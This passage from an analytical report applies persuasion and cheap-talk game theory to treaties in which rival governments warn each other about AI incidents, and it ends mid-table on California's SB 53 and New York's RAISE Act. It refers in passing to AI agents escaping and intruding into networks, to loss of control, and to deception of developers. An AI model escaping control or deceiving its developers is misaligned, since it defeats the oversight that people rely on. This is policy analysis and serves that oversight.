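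Logs can prove that an agent entered a particular network, but they can hardly prove that no agent has entered any network anywhere. A government that has nothing to hide and wants to reassure its rival therefore has no proof to disclose, so unravelling can't begin. A rule to report is most useful in this case, because only a rule can make the government's silence informative.

The example also suggests that a receiver should ask for rules on record-keeping as well as on warnings. When the share of escapes with usable logs rises from half to nine tenths, the incidents with 3 networks are disclosed even though nobody has a duty to report them. Requiring tamper-resistant logs that leave out the secrets could have that effect.

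### Evidence in place of commitment

Several papers examine when a sender with evidence can get as high a payoff as it would if it were bound by the rule that is best for it. In the hazard game, the receiver still gains nothing if the sender gets that payoff.

In a 2022 version of *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Maria Titova shows that a sender with verifiable evidence can do as well without committing in advance under three conditions. The sender must want the same reaction whatever the facts, the receiver must have only two possible actions, and the facts must vary along a fine scale instead of falling into two classes. In her version of the prosecutor and judge example, defendants have any degree of guilt from 0 to 100 percent, all equally likely, and the judge wants to convict those who are at least 70 percent guilty. The prosecutor claims "at least 40 percent guilty" whenever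 that is true. His claim covers 60 defendants in 100, of whom 30 meet the judge's standard, and the judge convicts all 60. He would get the same number under his best binding rule. He doesn't need the rule because his messages must be true, so he can't make the claim about defendants below 40 percent, and he already gets a conviction for those above it. If defendants were simply guilty or innocent, he couldn't prove an intermediate claim like this one.

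This is the best equilibrium for the prosecutor. In the worst one, the judge assumes that any vague claim comes from a defendant she would rather acquit, so he has to prove that each defendant passes the 70 percent mark, and she convicts only 30. A government that receives partial logs is in the judge's position. The logs might show that an agent broke in but not what it reached. The government will learn more if it is known for assuming that the missing part is harmless whenever the sender wants to cause alarm.

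Itai Arieli and Colin Stewart's *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* describes a later result by Titova and Zhang (2025) that gives more exact conditions. A sender who always wants the same reaction can do as well with evidence alone as it could by committing in advance if and only if it has a best commitment rule that doesn't randomise and never leaves it worse off than full disclosure would.

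Arieli and Stewart study a sender who doesn't know the facts and investigates in secret. The sender runs as many tests as it can and shows only the results it likes, and the receiver doesn't know how many tests there were. In their example, a buyer thinks a product is as likely to be good as bad, and will adopt it only if 75 percent confident that it's good. Suppose the seller can run only one test half of the time, two tests a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. A good product always passes, and a bad one passes any single test 20 percent of the time. The seller runs every test it can and shows one pass if it gets any.

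If the buyer knew that the seller had run only one test, a pass would justify 83 percent confidence. But repeated attempts raise a bad product's chance of at least one pass to a third. The buyer allows for this, is exactly 75 percent confident, and adopts. The seller makes a sale two thirds of the time, as it would under its best binding rule. A government could similarly commission several forensic analyses of an intrusion and release the most alarming. Its rival would correctly discount the analysis but might still act on it.

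This result also requires that the sender can always run at least one test and that the receiver has a "punishing" action. The receiver must be able to justify that action under some belief, and the sender must never prefer it to the actions that the sender's best rule would lead to. Such an action always exists when the sender wants the same reaction whatever the facts, because the action it likes least among those its best rule would lead to can serve as the punishment.

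Dai and colleagues are less optimistic about a similar situation. Their sender publicly commits to one test and reports the result, but can then run more tests privately and disclose only what suits it. They compare this to drug companies, which must report some preregistered clinical trials but can run others later and conceal the findings. The sender falls short of its commitment payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, and if the sender could gain from selective disclosure after its best test.

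In their example, a receiver has three possible actions, which could stand for ignoring a notice, checking computer systems and disconnecting data centres. The receiver checks its systems when the probability of a hazard reaches one third, and disconnects data centres when it reaches two thirds. The sender values the three actions at 0, 2 and 3 respectively. If the prior probability of a hazard is 0.2, the sender's best rule produces notices in 60 weeks out of 100, and each notice raises the receiver's probability to one third, just enough to make it check its systems. But after such a notice, the sender would like to investigate further, share any proof that the hazard is real, and suppress any proof that it isn't. The receiver knows this, so a notice without further proof makes it suspect that the sender looked and found nothing.

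The hazard game with two actions doesn't have this problem. After a warning, the receiver takes the strongest precaution, and after silence it is sure there is no hazard, so more evidence can't help the sender in either case. A treaty that requires only a small first response can work with a noisier trigger, but it also gives the sender a reason to keep looking for evidence that would prompt a bigger response.

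The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows the receiver to believe anything after seeing unexpected evidence, even something the evidence rules out. They need a stricter condition when they require the receiver's beliefs to be consistent with the evidence. For a sender who always wants the same reaction, that condition is equivalent to the one in Dai and colleagues. A real government might dismiss unexpected logs as forged, but nobody can forge evidence in these models.

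The discussion so far concerns commitment by the sender. Arieli and Stewart also cite papers, including one by Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in which the sender already holds verifiable evidence and the receiver might commit to a way of responding. Those papers identify conditions under which the receiver can't benefit from committing. Under those conditions, a rival gains nothing by announcing in advance how it will respond to each kind of log, because it does just as well by responding sensibly when the logs arrive. In Bayesian persuasion, however, the receiver can gain from committing, as the hazard game showed.

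### Triggers that never randomise

If the sender has no evidence to show, a rule adds something only if it improves on cheap talk. Kamenica and Lin's test for this rests on a theorem that commitment is valuable to the sender exactly when a committed sender would gain from randomising, which means treating identical facts differently. The theorem requires finitely many possible facts and actions, and it holds only for "generic" preferences, meaning all preferences except a set so small that a random draw would have zero probability of landing in it.

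One half of the proof is the earlier argument that a sender with no wish to swap its messages needs no rule. For the other half, suppose cheap talk already gives the sender as much as its best rule would. An unbound sender sends whichever message gets the reaction it prefers. Generic preferences rule out exact ties between reactions, so in any given circumstances the sender has no use for two messages that lead to different reactions. It can therefore get the same result without randomising.

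A treaty trigger doesn't randomise, because it fires whenever the specified event occurs and only then. The theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from such a treaty, since a sender who may not randomise can still gain from commitment, as the hazard game's sender does from full disclosure. A fixed trigger can also imitate a random one by depending on details that don't affect the danger, such as the type of server an agent was running on.

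Severity is a more natural substitute. Suppose that out of 100 weeks, 20 have a severe incident, 20 have a moderate one and 60 have none. The receiver loses 100 from a severe incident unless it disconnects its data centres, and it loses 50 whenever it disconnects. Disconnecting prevents no damage from moderate incidents, so a fully informed receiver would disconnect only for severe ones. The sender wants the receiver to disconnect every week.

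If the trigger is "moderate or worse", it fires in 40 weeks, and half of the notices concern severe incidents. After each notice, the receiver's probability of a severe incident is 0.5, which equals its action threshold, so it disconnects in all 40 weeks. Deliberate false alarms could produce at most the same number of disconnections in the hazard game. Notices of moderate incidents have the same effect here as those false alarms, even though every notice is true.

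This looks like a counterexample to Kamenica and Lin. Cheap talk would get the sender nothing, so commitment is valuable, yet the best trigger doesn't randomise. The explanation is that after a notice the receiver is exactly indifferent between acting and not acting. The proof excludes ties of this kind by requiring that the receiver have a single best action whenever it learns only that the facts lie in some particular set. A small change in the cost of disconnecting breaks the tie:

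| Cost of disconnecting | Action threshold | Precautions in 100 weeks if the rule may randomise | Precautions in 100 weeks under the best fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.49 | 40.8 | 40 ("moderate or worse") |
| 50 | 0.50 | 40 | 40 ("moderate or worse") |
| 51 | 0.51 | 39.2 | 20 ("severe") |

At a cost of 49, the sender would like to add false alarms in slightly under 1 of the 60 weeks with no incident. At 51, it would like to leave out slightly under 1 of the 20 moderate incidents. Both adjustments require it to treat identical weeks differently, as the theorem predicts. The gain from randomising can still be small when the gain from commitment is large. At a cost of 49, for example, randomising adds less than one precaution, while commitment adds more than 40. Kamenica and Lin confirm that this is possible for a wider class of preferences.

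The table also shows that the sender loses much more from a trigger that is too broad than from one that is slightly too narrow. The slightly narrow trigger loses only a fraction of a precaution. But if the trigger is "moderate or worse" and disconnecting costs 51, the receiver ignores every notice, including the 20 about severe incidents. With more grades of severity, the drafters could set the trigger closer to the threshold without crossing it, and on a continuous scale a cutoff can do everything that randomising could.

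A graded trigger is easier to verify than deliberate false alarms. An inspector with access to the records can check whether an incident was at least moderate, but nobody can check afterwards whether a secret coin toss called for a false alarm. The receiver still gains nothing from a bare "moderate or worse" notice. If the notice also had to give the grade, the receiver would disconnect only in the 20 severe weeks, and its average loss would fall from 20 a week to 10. The receiver's negotiators should therefore care at least as much about what a notice must contain as about what triggers it.

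### An experiment with an urn

Fréchette and colleagues tested these ideas on 384 undergraduates at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The experiment has the structure of the hazard game with a prior of one third and a threshold of one half, and a "red" message corresponds to a warning.

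Each round has up to three stages. In the commitment stage, the sender sets how often each colour of ball will lead to a red, blue or empty message, and the receiver sees these settings. In the revision stage, the sender learns the colour of the ball and can secretly choose a new setting for it. In the guessing stage, the receiver says what it would guess after each possible message. The computer draws the message from the announced settings with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the revision. This probability is the rule reliability, and at 100 percent there is no revision stage.

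In half of the treatments, senders could send any message about any ball. In the other half, the software blocked false colours, so a sender could only report the true colour or send an empty message. The students kept the same role for 25 paid rounds and got a new random partner each round. Fréchette and colleagues analysed the last ten rounds, after the students had gained some experience.

They used the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make to measure how much the senders revealed. A correlation of 1 means the messages fully reveal the colour, and 0 means they are useless.

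| Messages | | Reliability 20% | Reliability 80% | Reliability 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable | Predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Stronger commitment made senders reveal more when receivers couldn't check the messages, and less when they could. The theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain by a general taste for honesty or by confusion, since either would push both results in the same direction. But the change from the lowest to the highest level of commitment was only 68 percent of the predicted size when messages couldn't be checked, and 26 percent when they could.

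In theory, verifiable and unverifiable messages should be equally informative under full commitment, but the correlation was 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 with unverifiable ones. A receiver who bargains for a binding rule should therefore try to get verifiable evidence as well.

In the treatments with 80 percent reliability, senders had a chance to break their word. With unverifiable messages, the correlation was 0.43 under the announced settings and 0.02 under the secret revisions. Senders who had promised to report many blue balls truthfully mostly switched to "red" once they saw the ball. With verifiable messages, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because senders who had planned to conceal some red balls chose to prove they were red.

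Receivers seem to have understood this temptation. With unverifiable messages and full commitment, they were about 40 percentage points more likely to guess red when the announced settings made red the better guess. When commitment was only 20 percent reliable, the difference was about 6 points.

A large minority of senders made no use of commitment, behaving in the commitment stage as if nothing bound them. Fréchette and colleagues call them commitment blind. In the unverifiable treatment with 80 percent reliability, 30 percent of the observed strategies were commitment blind. These senders announced that they would say "red" whatever the ball's color, and then did so, so the receiver learned nothing. In the matching verifiable treatment the share was 33 percent, but there such senders proved every red ball and sent an empty message for every blue one, so the receiver learned nearly everything.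 The share of strategies close to the theoretical optimum was 46 percent in the unverifiable treatment and 23 percent in the verifiable one. A statistical model that allowed for different types of sender and for random mistakes reproduced 70 to 80 percent of the gap between verifiable and unverifiable messages under full commitment.

The experiment doesn't show why these senders ignored their opportunity. They may have misunderstood how commitment worked, misjudged the receivers, or copied what they did in the revision stage. A government might similarly draft a trigger so broad that it fires all the time, reasoning that more warnings must mean more precautions.

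*Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports two more treatments, both with full commitment and unverifiable messages. One changed the payments so that a rational receiver would guess red only when at least 75 percent sure. Senders revealed more, though the increase was much smaller than the theory predicts. This supports the idea that a receiver who is harder to persuade gets better information. It is also evidence against the suspicion that senders were reacting only to the game's complexity, because their task was no more complicated than before.

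The other treatment removed the empty message and showed the receivers' behavior more clearly. When the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, they guessed red only 57 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when it didn't. Some guessed blue even when the evidence for red was conclusive. Most receivers behaved as if each had a consistent threshold for guessing red, but some thresholds were much too high and others much too low. A sender who sends as many false alarms as a perfectly rational receiver would tolerate will therefore lose many real receivers. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that, in the main experiment, senders with unverifiable messages and full commitment would have earned the most by being somewhat more truthful than is optimal in theory, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50.

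Other laboratory tests gave senders an easier task. According to Fréchette and colleagues, Nguyen (2017) let senders choose from a short list of ready-made rules, and a large fraction picked the one that worked best given how receivers behaved, which was to reveal part of the truth. This suggests that commitment blindness might be less common among negotiators choosing among a few well-explained draft treaties.

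Experiments with students can test whether people understand that a binding promise makes a message more credible. In a game with three balls and a $2 prize, most of the students understood this, at least roughly. If they hadn't, it would be hard to expect officials to understand it in a crisis. The experimenters could also vary commitment while holding everything else fixed, which no historical comparison allows.

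But the students knew the contents of the urn and exactly what the sender wanted, whereas rival governments disagree about how likely an AI hazard is and about each other's aims. The students also had 15 practice rounds, with full feedback after each, before the rounds that counted, while governments may face only a handful of serious incidents. Governments have analysts and lawyers who might prevent some of the students' mistakes, but they also have officials whose careers depend on what a notice reveals, and no student faced that pressure. Most importantly for a disclosure rule, the students knew how likely the computer was to enforce the sender's announced settings, whereas a rival state would have to estimate that probability itself.

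## How firm must the commitment be, and can a track record replace it?

A government that has signed a disclosure rule can still break it. When an incident happens, a minister may pressure the agency that sends the notices, and the agency may give in. The rival sees only a notice or the absence of one, so it has to allow for the possibility that the agency may have given in.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this situation. The official report follows the announced rule with a fixed probability (the rule reliability). Otherwise, the sender chooses any message it likes after learning the facts. Like both senders in the hazard game, this sender cares only about what the receiver does.

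### How much reliability the hazard game needs

Take the sender who wants precautions, with a prior of 0.2 and an action threshold of 0.5, and let r be the rule reliability. An official who is free to choose always sends a warning. To offset those warnings as far as possible, the rule should require a warning in every hazardous week and forbid one in every safe week. In 100 weeks the receiver then hears 20 real warnings, because in hazardous weeks the free official does what the rule says anyway, and 80 × (1 − r) false ones. It acts only if at least half of the warnings are real:

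20 ≥ 80 × (1 − r), so r ≥ 0.75.

At 75 percent reliability, the sender issues 20 real and 20 false warnings in 100 weeks, and the receiver disconnects its data centres all 40 times. At 74 percent, the sender issues almost 21 false warnings, and the receiver ignores every warning, including the real ones.

Above 75 percent reliability, this sender gains nothing from being more reliable, because it already gets the 40 precautions that a fully binding rule would give it. It uses the extra reliability to write deliberate false alarms into the rule. At 90 percent, for example, interference produces 8 false alarms in 100 weeks and the rule can add 12 more. The receiver's average loss therefore stays at 20 a week. If the treaty instead forbids deliberate false alarms, the receiver's loss is 10 + 40 × (1 − r), which is 14 at 90 percent reliability and 10 at 100 percent. So the receiver benefits from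 a more reliable sender only if it has also bargained over the rule's terms.

Now take the sender who wants calm, whose rival starts with a prior of 0.6. An official who is free to choose stays silent. If the rule requires a report of every hazard, 100 weeks contain 40 silences that are truly safe and 60 × (1 − r) that hide a hazard. The receiver stands down during a silence if

40 ≥ 60 × (1 − r), so r ≥ 1/3.

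This sender can break its rule in two hazardous weeks out of three and still reassure its rival. It needs less reliability because it has less to change. The eager warner has to move the odds of a hazard from 1 in 4 against the receiver's acting (20 hazardous weeks to 80 safe ones) up to even, while the concealer only has to bring them down from 60 to 40. In general, with p for the prior and t for the threshold, a warning moves the receiver if

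r ≥ 1 − p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t,

and a silence does if

r ≥ 1 − (1 − p)/p × t/(1 − t).

| Sender wants | Prior | Action threshold | Lowest workable reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions | 0.2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Precautions | 0.02 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Precautions | 0.02 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Calm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Calm | 0.6 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Calm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 89% |

A rival is very unlikely to believe that any government is 98 percent reliable, so a state that wants to warn about a rare hazard should probably ask for a response that places little burden on the rival. These figures also assume that the trigger catches every hazard. If it misses one in five, the 75 percent in the top row rises to 79 percent.

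This formula helps explain some of the urn experiment's results. With a prior of one third and a threshold of one half, the lowest workable reliability is 50 percent, which is why the theory predicted useless messages at 20 percent and equally informative ones at 80 and 100. The students' unverifiable messages followed this pattern. But no treatment came near 50 percent, so nobody knows whether the students would have stopped listening suddenly or gradually as reliability fell. A gradual decline seems more likely because their personal thresholds for guessing red varied so much.

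The sender and the rival may also disagree about r. Suppose the sender thinks its reliability is 90 percent and writes the 12 extra false alarms into its rule, but the rival thinks it is 80 percent. The rival then expects about 27 false alarms for every 20 real warnings and ignores every warning. If the rule had included no deliberate false alarms, the rival would have expected only 16 and would have acted on the warnings. A sender that doesn't know how far its rival trusts it should therefore promise more honesty than the theory requires.

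A good average record can hide failures in the weeks when a warner is tempted to break its rule, which are the only weeks that matter in the hazard game. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their model to let reliability vary with the facts, as when an autocrat interferes with the media more in a country with abundant resources. If an eager warner breaks its rule in 21 of the 80 safe weeks and never in a hazardous one, it has followed the rule 79 percent of the time, but false alarms outnumber real warnings and the receiver ignores them. A government that reports every small AI incident on time may also have an excellent average and still hide the one incident that would humiliate it.

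Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sudden collapse like the one at 75 percent happens, for some prior and some level of reliability, whenever full disclosure would sometimes prevent the sender from getting its favourite response. They also find that the collapse rarely happens as soon as reliability falls below 100 percent, unless the receiver must rule out some possibility completely before it will do what the sender wants. If the rival would disconnect only when it was certain of a hazard, the slightest doubt about the rule would make warnings useless. Otherwise, a disclosure rule can still work despite some interference.

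### When a less reliable sender reveals more

In another example from the same article, the receiver gains when the sender becomes less reliable. A head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. Before seeing the report, the firm thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. It makes a large investment if it is at least 75 percent confident that the economy is good, a small one if it is at least 25 percent confident, and none otherwise.

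If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best report is only partly informative. A favourable result leaves the firm 75 percent confident and an unfavourable one leaves it 25 percent confident, so it always invests something. The firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

If the bank resists pressure only two times in three, the blurred report can no longer make the firm 75 percent confident that the economy is good, because the leader orders a favourable result whenever the bank gives in. To restore that confidence, she has to commission a report that reveals the truth. A favourable result then comes two thirds of the time and leaves the firm exactly 75 percent confident. An unfavourable result proves that the economy is bad, and the firm doesn't invest. The firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank is any weaker, even a fully revealing report can't produce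 a large investment, so the leader may as well reveal nothing, and the firm's expected profit falls back to 1/4.

The firm gains because it has a middle option, a small investment. The leader's blurred report kept the firm making that investment by hiding bad news it could have used. The hazard game has only two responses, and under the eager warner's best rule silence already proves that there is no hazard, so there is nothing more to reveal when reliability drops. A treaty with graded responses, such as checking logs and then disconnecting data centres, would be closer to the central bank's case.

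None of this gives a rival state that can help write the rule a reason to prefer a weak one. A fully revealing report from a fully independent bank would earn the firm 1/2.

### What a count of notices can catch

A receiver that can't see how officials decide which notices to send can still count the notices. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a sender that can depart from its announced rule undetected as long as each message still goes out as often as the rule implies. They call a rule credible if, given how the receiver reacts, the sender wouldn't benefit from any such departure.

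Their example of a rule that fails involves a used-car dealer. Thirty of her 100 cars are good, and a buyer wants at least an even chance of getting a good one. If she could bind herself, she would pass the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, like the prosecutor with his defendants. But an unsold good car is worth more to her than an unsold bad one, so she would rather fail the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. Buyers would still see 60 passes and 40 fails. Buyers who understand this won't buy, and no other informative rule does better.

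A school that grades its students under the same rule has no such temptation if it gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. Swapping the two students' grades would hurt the school, so employers can trust the grades once they see how many of each grade it gives out.

The eager warner in the hazard game falls between the dealer and the school. It wants a precaution equally in every week, hazardous or safe, so it gains nothing by moving a warning from a hazardous week to a safe one. Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible for a sender like this. The rival only has to check that there are 40 notices in 100 weeks, because the sender has no reason to attach them to the wrong weeks.

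That result depends on the sender's indifference, and a rival is unlikely to be indifferent. Suppose the sender gains from the receiver's losses, and a warning reduces the receiver's loss by 50 in a hazardous week but increases it by 50 in a safe one. This sender would keep quiet in all 20 hazardous weeks and send its 40 warnings in safe ones. A receiver that trusted the count would then lose an average of 40 a week, twice as much as if it had ignored every notice. Lin and Liu prove that when the two sides' interests are opposed like this, and the receiver can count the warnings but not check them, the sender can convey no useful information. A sender that would share the damage from a hazard in the rival's networks is more like the school. It wants precautions most when they are needed, and if the receiver has only two responses, the sender's best rule still works.

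A concealer could use the same trick with severity. If it has to report 20 of 60 incidents, it would prefer to report the 20 that embarrass it least. The number of notices would look right, but these are probably also the incidents its rival least needs to hear about.

There is some evidence that publishing a count changes behaviour. In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then regulated US stockbrokers, made them disclose what percentage of their recommendations were "buy", "hold" or "sell". *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) cites studies which found that "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total and that share prices responded more strongly to those that remained. Investors apparently found a "buy" more persuasive when a smaller share of recommendations were "buys".

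Brokers, however, issue thousands of recommendations. Lin and Liu's main model assumes unlimited cases, and a finite sample approaches it only as the sample grows. In ten weeks of the hazard game, an honest sender that reports every hazard and nothing else would send two notices on average, but exactly two only 30 percent of the time and none 11 percent of the time. A rival that receives few or no notices therefore can't easily tell whether there were few hazards or the sender broke its promise.

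Even so, counting the sender's messages may help in a long relationship where the receiver never learns the truth. *Dynamic cheap talk without feedback* finds that repeated interaction can partly restore commitment in that case, because it limits how often the sender can use each message.

### Disbelief as a punishment

*Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2023) mentions several things that might hold a sender to its word: the design of institutions, contracts, algorithms and the wish to keep a good reputation. Reputation is the only one that rival states would have without setting anything up, as long as they expect to warn each other again.

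In Best and Quigley's model, a permanent sender faces a new receiver in each period. The sender learns the facts and sends a nonbinding message. After the receiver acts, some evidence about the truth comes out, and later receivers see the whole record. They can punish a lie only by not believing the sender for a while.

In the hazard game version of the model, each precaution is worth 1 to the eager warner. A false alarm in a safe week gains it 1, so it must lose at least 1 if caught. While the rival ignores it, it loses the precautions that its true warnings would have produced, which are worth 0.2 a week. The rival must therefore ignore it for at least five weeks, and for longer if the warner values the future less than the present. This minimum equals the average wait for one real hazard. For a hazard that occurs once in five years, the punishment must last at least five years, and the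 officials who raised the false alarm may have left office long before it ends.

Evidence that is sometimes wrong makes punishment expensive for honest senders too. Let q be the probability that the evidence points the right way. A false alarm now gets caught only with probability q, so the punishment has to be worth 1/q. But after a true warning, the evidence wrongly contradicts the sender with probability 1 − q, and it suffers the same punishment. The honest sender's average gain per week is

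0.2 × (1 − (1 − q)/q).

Over 100 weeks, that is equivalent to 20 precautions if the evidence is perfect, about 18 if it is right 90% of the time, 13 if it is right 75% of the time, and none if it is no better than a coin toss. The rival is also worse off, because it ignores true warnings during each punishment.

Even with perfect evidence, this sender can't get the 40 precautions it could have had under a binding rule. That rule includes 20 deliberate false alarms. Without an outside commitment, the rival has to punish every one of them, because otherwise the sender would raise more, and the punishments cancel the gains. Best and Quigley prove more generally that a patient sender can do as well as a committed one if and only if the evidence is perfect and the sender's best rule never treats identical facts differently.

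The sender gains nothing from false alarms, so it loses nothing by telling the truth, and a truthful sender with perfect evidence cuts the receiver's average loss from 20 to 10. The receiver may therefore be better off with a sender that fears for its reputation than with one that has committed to a rule it designed itself.

Best and Quigley describe two devices that could recover what the sender loses. In one, the sender tosses a coin under a cup and peeks at it before sending its message, and the receiver lifts the cup afterwards. Two governments could do this by sealing a random number between 1 and 100 in an envelope for each week and allowing a false alarm only if the number is 25 or lower. Opening the envelope afterwards would show whether a false alarm was within the rules, which removes the objection that nobody can check a secret coin toss. If the evidence about hazards is perfect,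 the sender gets its 40 precautions without punishment.

The other device is a third party who keeps the record and publishes only a rating, "good" or "bad". After the rating has stayed good for many periods, the third party tests the sender's messages against the evidence, and if the sender fails, nobody believes it for a fixed time. Receivers don't know when the next test is due. This matters because the sender will sometimes build up a margin and use it to lie, and a receiver who could see the full record would know when. In the 2024 version of *Persuasion for the long run*, such coarse summaries can support any outcome that the sender prefers to a single round of cheap talk, without punishments that lower payoffs. The 2017 version gets close to the committed sender's payoff by making the good phases very long, so that luck averages out. With only one serious AI incident a year, that averaging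 would take a long time.

Unlike these receivers, rival states don't leave after one period, so they can threaten more than disbelief. But a lasting rival also has more reason to relent, because ignoring true warnings hurts it and both sides might prefer to start afresh after a lie. A sender who expects the rival to relent has less reason to fear punishment. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an adviser and a decision-maker who meet repeatedly. In principle, the threat of punishment can give the decision-maker its best possible outcome. If the two can renegotiate, no outcome close to that one survives, and the outcomes that do are typically compromises between their interests.

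### Officials who would rather not be wrong

So far, the sender has cared about its reputation only because it helps to get the one reaction the sender wants from its rival. An official may also fear for his or her own reputation, and this fear deters true warnings as well as false ones.

An official who expects as much blame for a false alarm as for a missed hazard will warn only if a hazard is more likely than not. If the rival wants to check its logs whenever the probability reaches 10 percent, it will get no warning of incidents between 10 and 50 percent, even though neither government wants to hide them.

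*Crying wolf* (2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, which suggest that fear of being criticized for a warning is common. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn society averaged 5.25 if they could do so anonymously and 4.56 if they had to give their names. In another study, people would pay more to stay anonymous when warning about a storm with a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people than about one with a 99 percent chance of killing a million, though the expected harm is about the same. Chinese participants were more willing to pay for anonymity than Americans were. Five hundred AI researchers also worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than of a likely, smaller one.

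The warnings were hypothetical, and most of the differences were less than one point on the scale. But the participants' worry was reasonable. In another study, judges and lawyers thought a warning was less justified if the risk had not come true, even though the warner couldn't have known the outcome.

Participants in the studies were less reluctant to warn when there was objective evidence of the risk or when other people had already warned. An official about to tell a rival state that an AI agent may have escaped will probably have neither, and a government cannot warn its rival anonymously. A disclosure rule might make the official less reluctant, because someone who sends a required notice can blame the rule if it turns out to be a false alarm. Giving the probability of the hazard in the notice should also help, since participants blamed a mistaken warner less if the warner had said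 how unlikely the risk was.

A government's concern for its reputation can make its track record misleading. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) finds that experts with stronger career concerns want more evidence before they recommend something risky, and that under a mild condition, experts with better reputations need at least as much evidence as those with worse ones. *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) presents a related model in which analysts with a high reputation make fewer risky calls and are right more often when they do make one. If a warning is the risky call, a government whose warnings nearly always prove right may be withholding warnings in doubtful cases. Its rival should ask how many hazards it failed to warn about, as well as how many of its warnings were false.

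In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a model by Saed Alizamir, Francis de Véricourt and Shouqiang Wang, the public agency also distorts its warnings for the sake of its reputation. It plays threats down when its reputation is low and sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high. Reputation here means how accurate the receiver believes the agency's information is, not how honest the receiver believes the agency is.

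The agency plays threats down more as a low reputation improves, and exaggerates them more as a high one declines. The distortion therefore grows as its reputation approaches the moderate range from either side, but disappears inside that range. A rival trying to correct for this distortion would need to know quite precisely how the agency saw its own reputation, and could easily correct in the wrong direction.

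### How long a record would have to be

A rival might try to learn from experience whether a sender keeps its word. Suppose a treaty allows the eager warner's 25 percent false alarm rate, so that half of an honest sender's warnings prove right. A cheat sends the same number of warnings but times them to suit its diplomacy, regardless of the facts, and only 20 percent prove right. Because the number of warnings is the same, the rival can't catch the cheat by counting them and has to find out which ones were true.

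The rival could judge a sender dishonest if no more than one of its first five warnings is confirmed. An honest sender whose warnings each have a one-half chance of being confirmed would fail this test 19 percent of the time (6 in 32). A cheat whose warnings each have a one-in-five chance would pass 26 percent of the time. If the rival waits for 20 warnings and judges a sender dishonest when six or fewer are confirmed, these error rates fall to about 6 and 9 percent.

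Those figures hold only if the rival eventually learns the truth about every warning. If investigators can confirm only 60 percent of real hazards, the share of warnings they confirm drops to 30 percent for an honest sender and 12 percent for a cheat.

| Warnings | Real hazards that investigators can confirm | Condemn if confirmed warnings number | Honest senders condemned | Cheats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
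| 5 | All | At most 1 | 19% | 26% |
| 20 | All | At most 6 | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 60% | At most 1 | 53% | 11% |
| 20 | 60% | At most 3 | 11% | 21% |

With five warnings and patchy confirmation, the test wrongly labels more than half of honest senders as dishonest. Even with 20 warnings, patchy confirmation makes the errors about twice as large as before.

A pass alone also won't convince a suspicious rival. If the rival initially gives the sender a 10 percent chance of being honest and can confirm every real hazard, a pass after five warnings raises that chance to 26 percent, and a pass after 20 raises it to only 55 percent.

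In the hazard game, 20 warnings take about 50 weeks. If serious AI incidents led to two warnings a year, the rival would need ten years to see that many, and by then the officials, the laboratories and the AI systems would all have changed. The early part of the record might no longer be a useful guide to how the government behaves.

Warnings about AI incidents would probably be harder to confirm than warnings about storms or epidemics. If the receiver disconnects its data centres after a warning and no agent appears, it can't tell whether the precaution worked or the warning was false. The best evidence about the agent is likely to be in the sender's logs, which even an honest sender may have good reasons not to share. A state suspected of concealing incidents is even harder to assess, because its record consists mostly of silences. Its rival can tell that a silence was dishonest only by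 discovering the hidden incident, and can almost never confirm that a silence was honest. The rival could build a longer record by also scoring minor incidents, but officials have the least reason to lie about those.

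## Do the triggers in existing AI incident rules fire when they should?

The calculations so far assumed that the trigger had known rates of hits and false alarms. In practice, a trigger is a few lines of legal text that someone at a company has to apply, often before anyone knows exactly what happened. Legislators have recently written several such triggers, and two intrusions by AI agents in 2026 make it possible to check how well they work.

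These rules require AI companies to report incidents to public authorities where they operate or sell, and none obliges one state to warn another. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and no US federal law requires companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The wording of existing rules is also the obvious model for a treaty trigger. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

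### What companies must report

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
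| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
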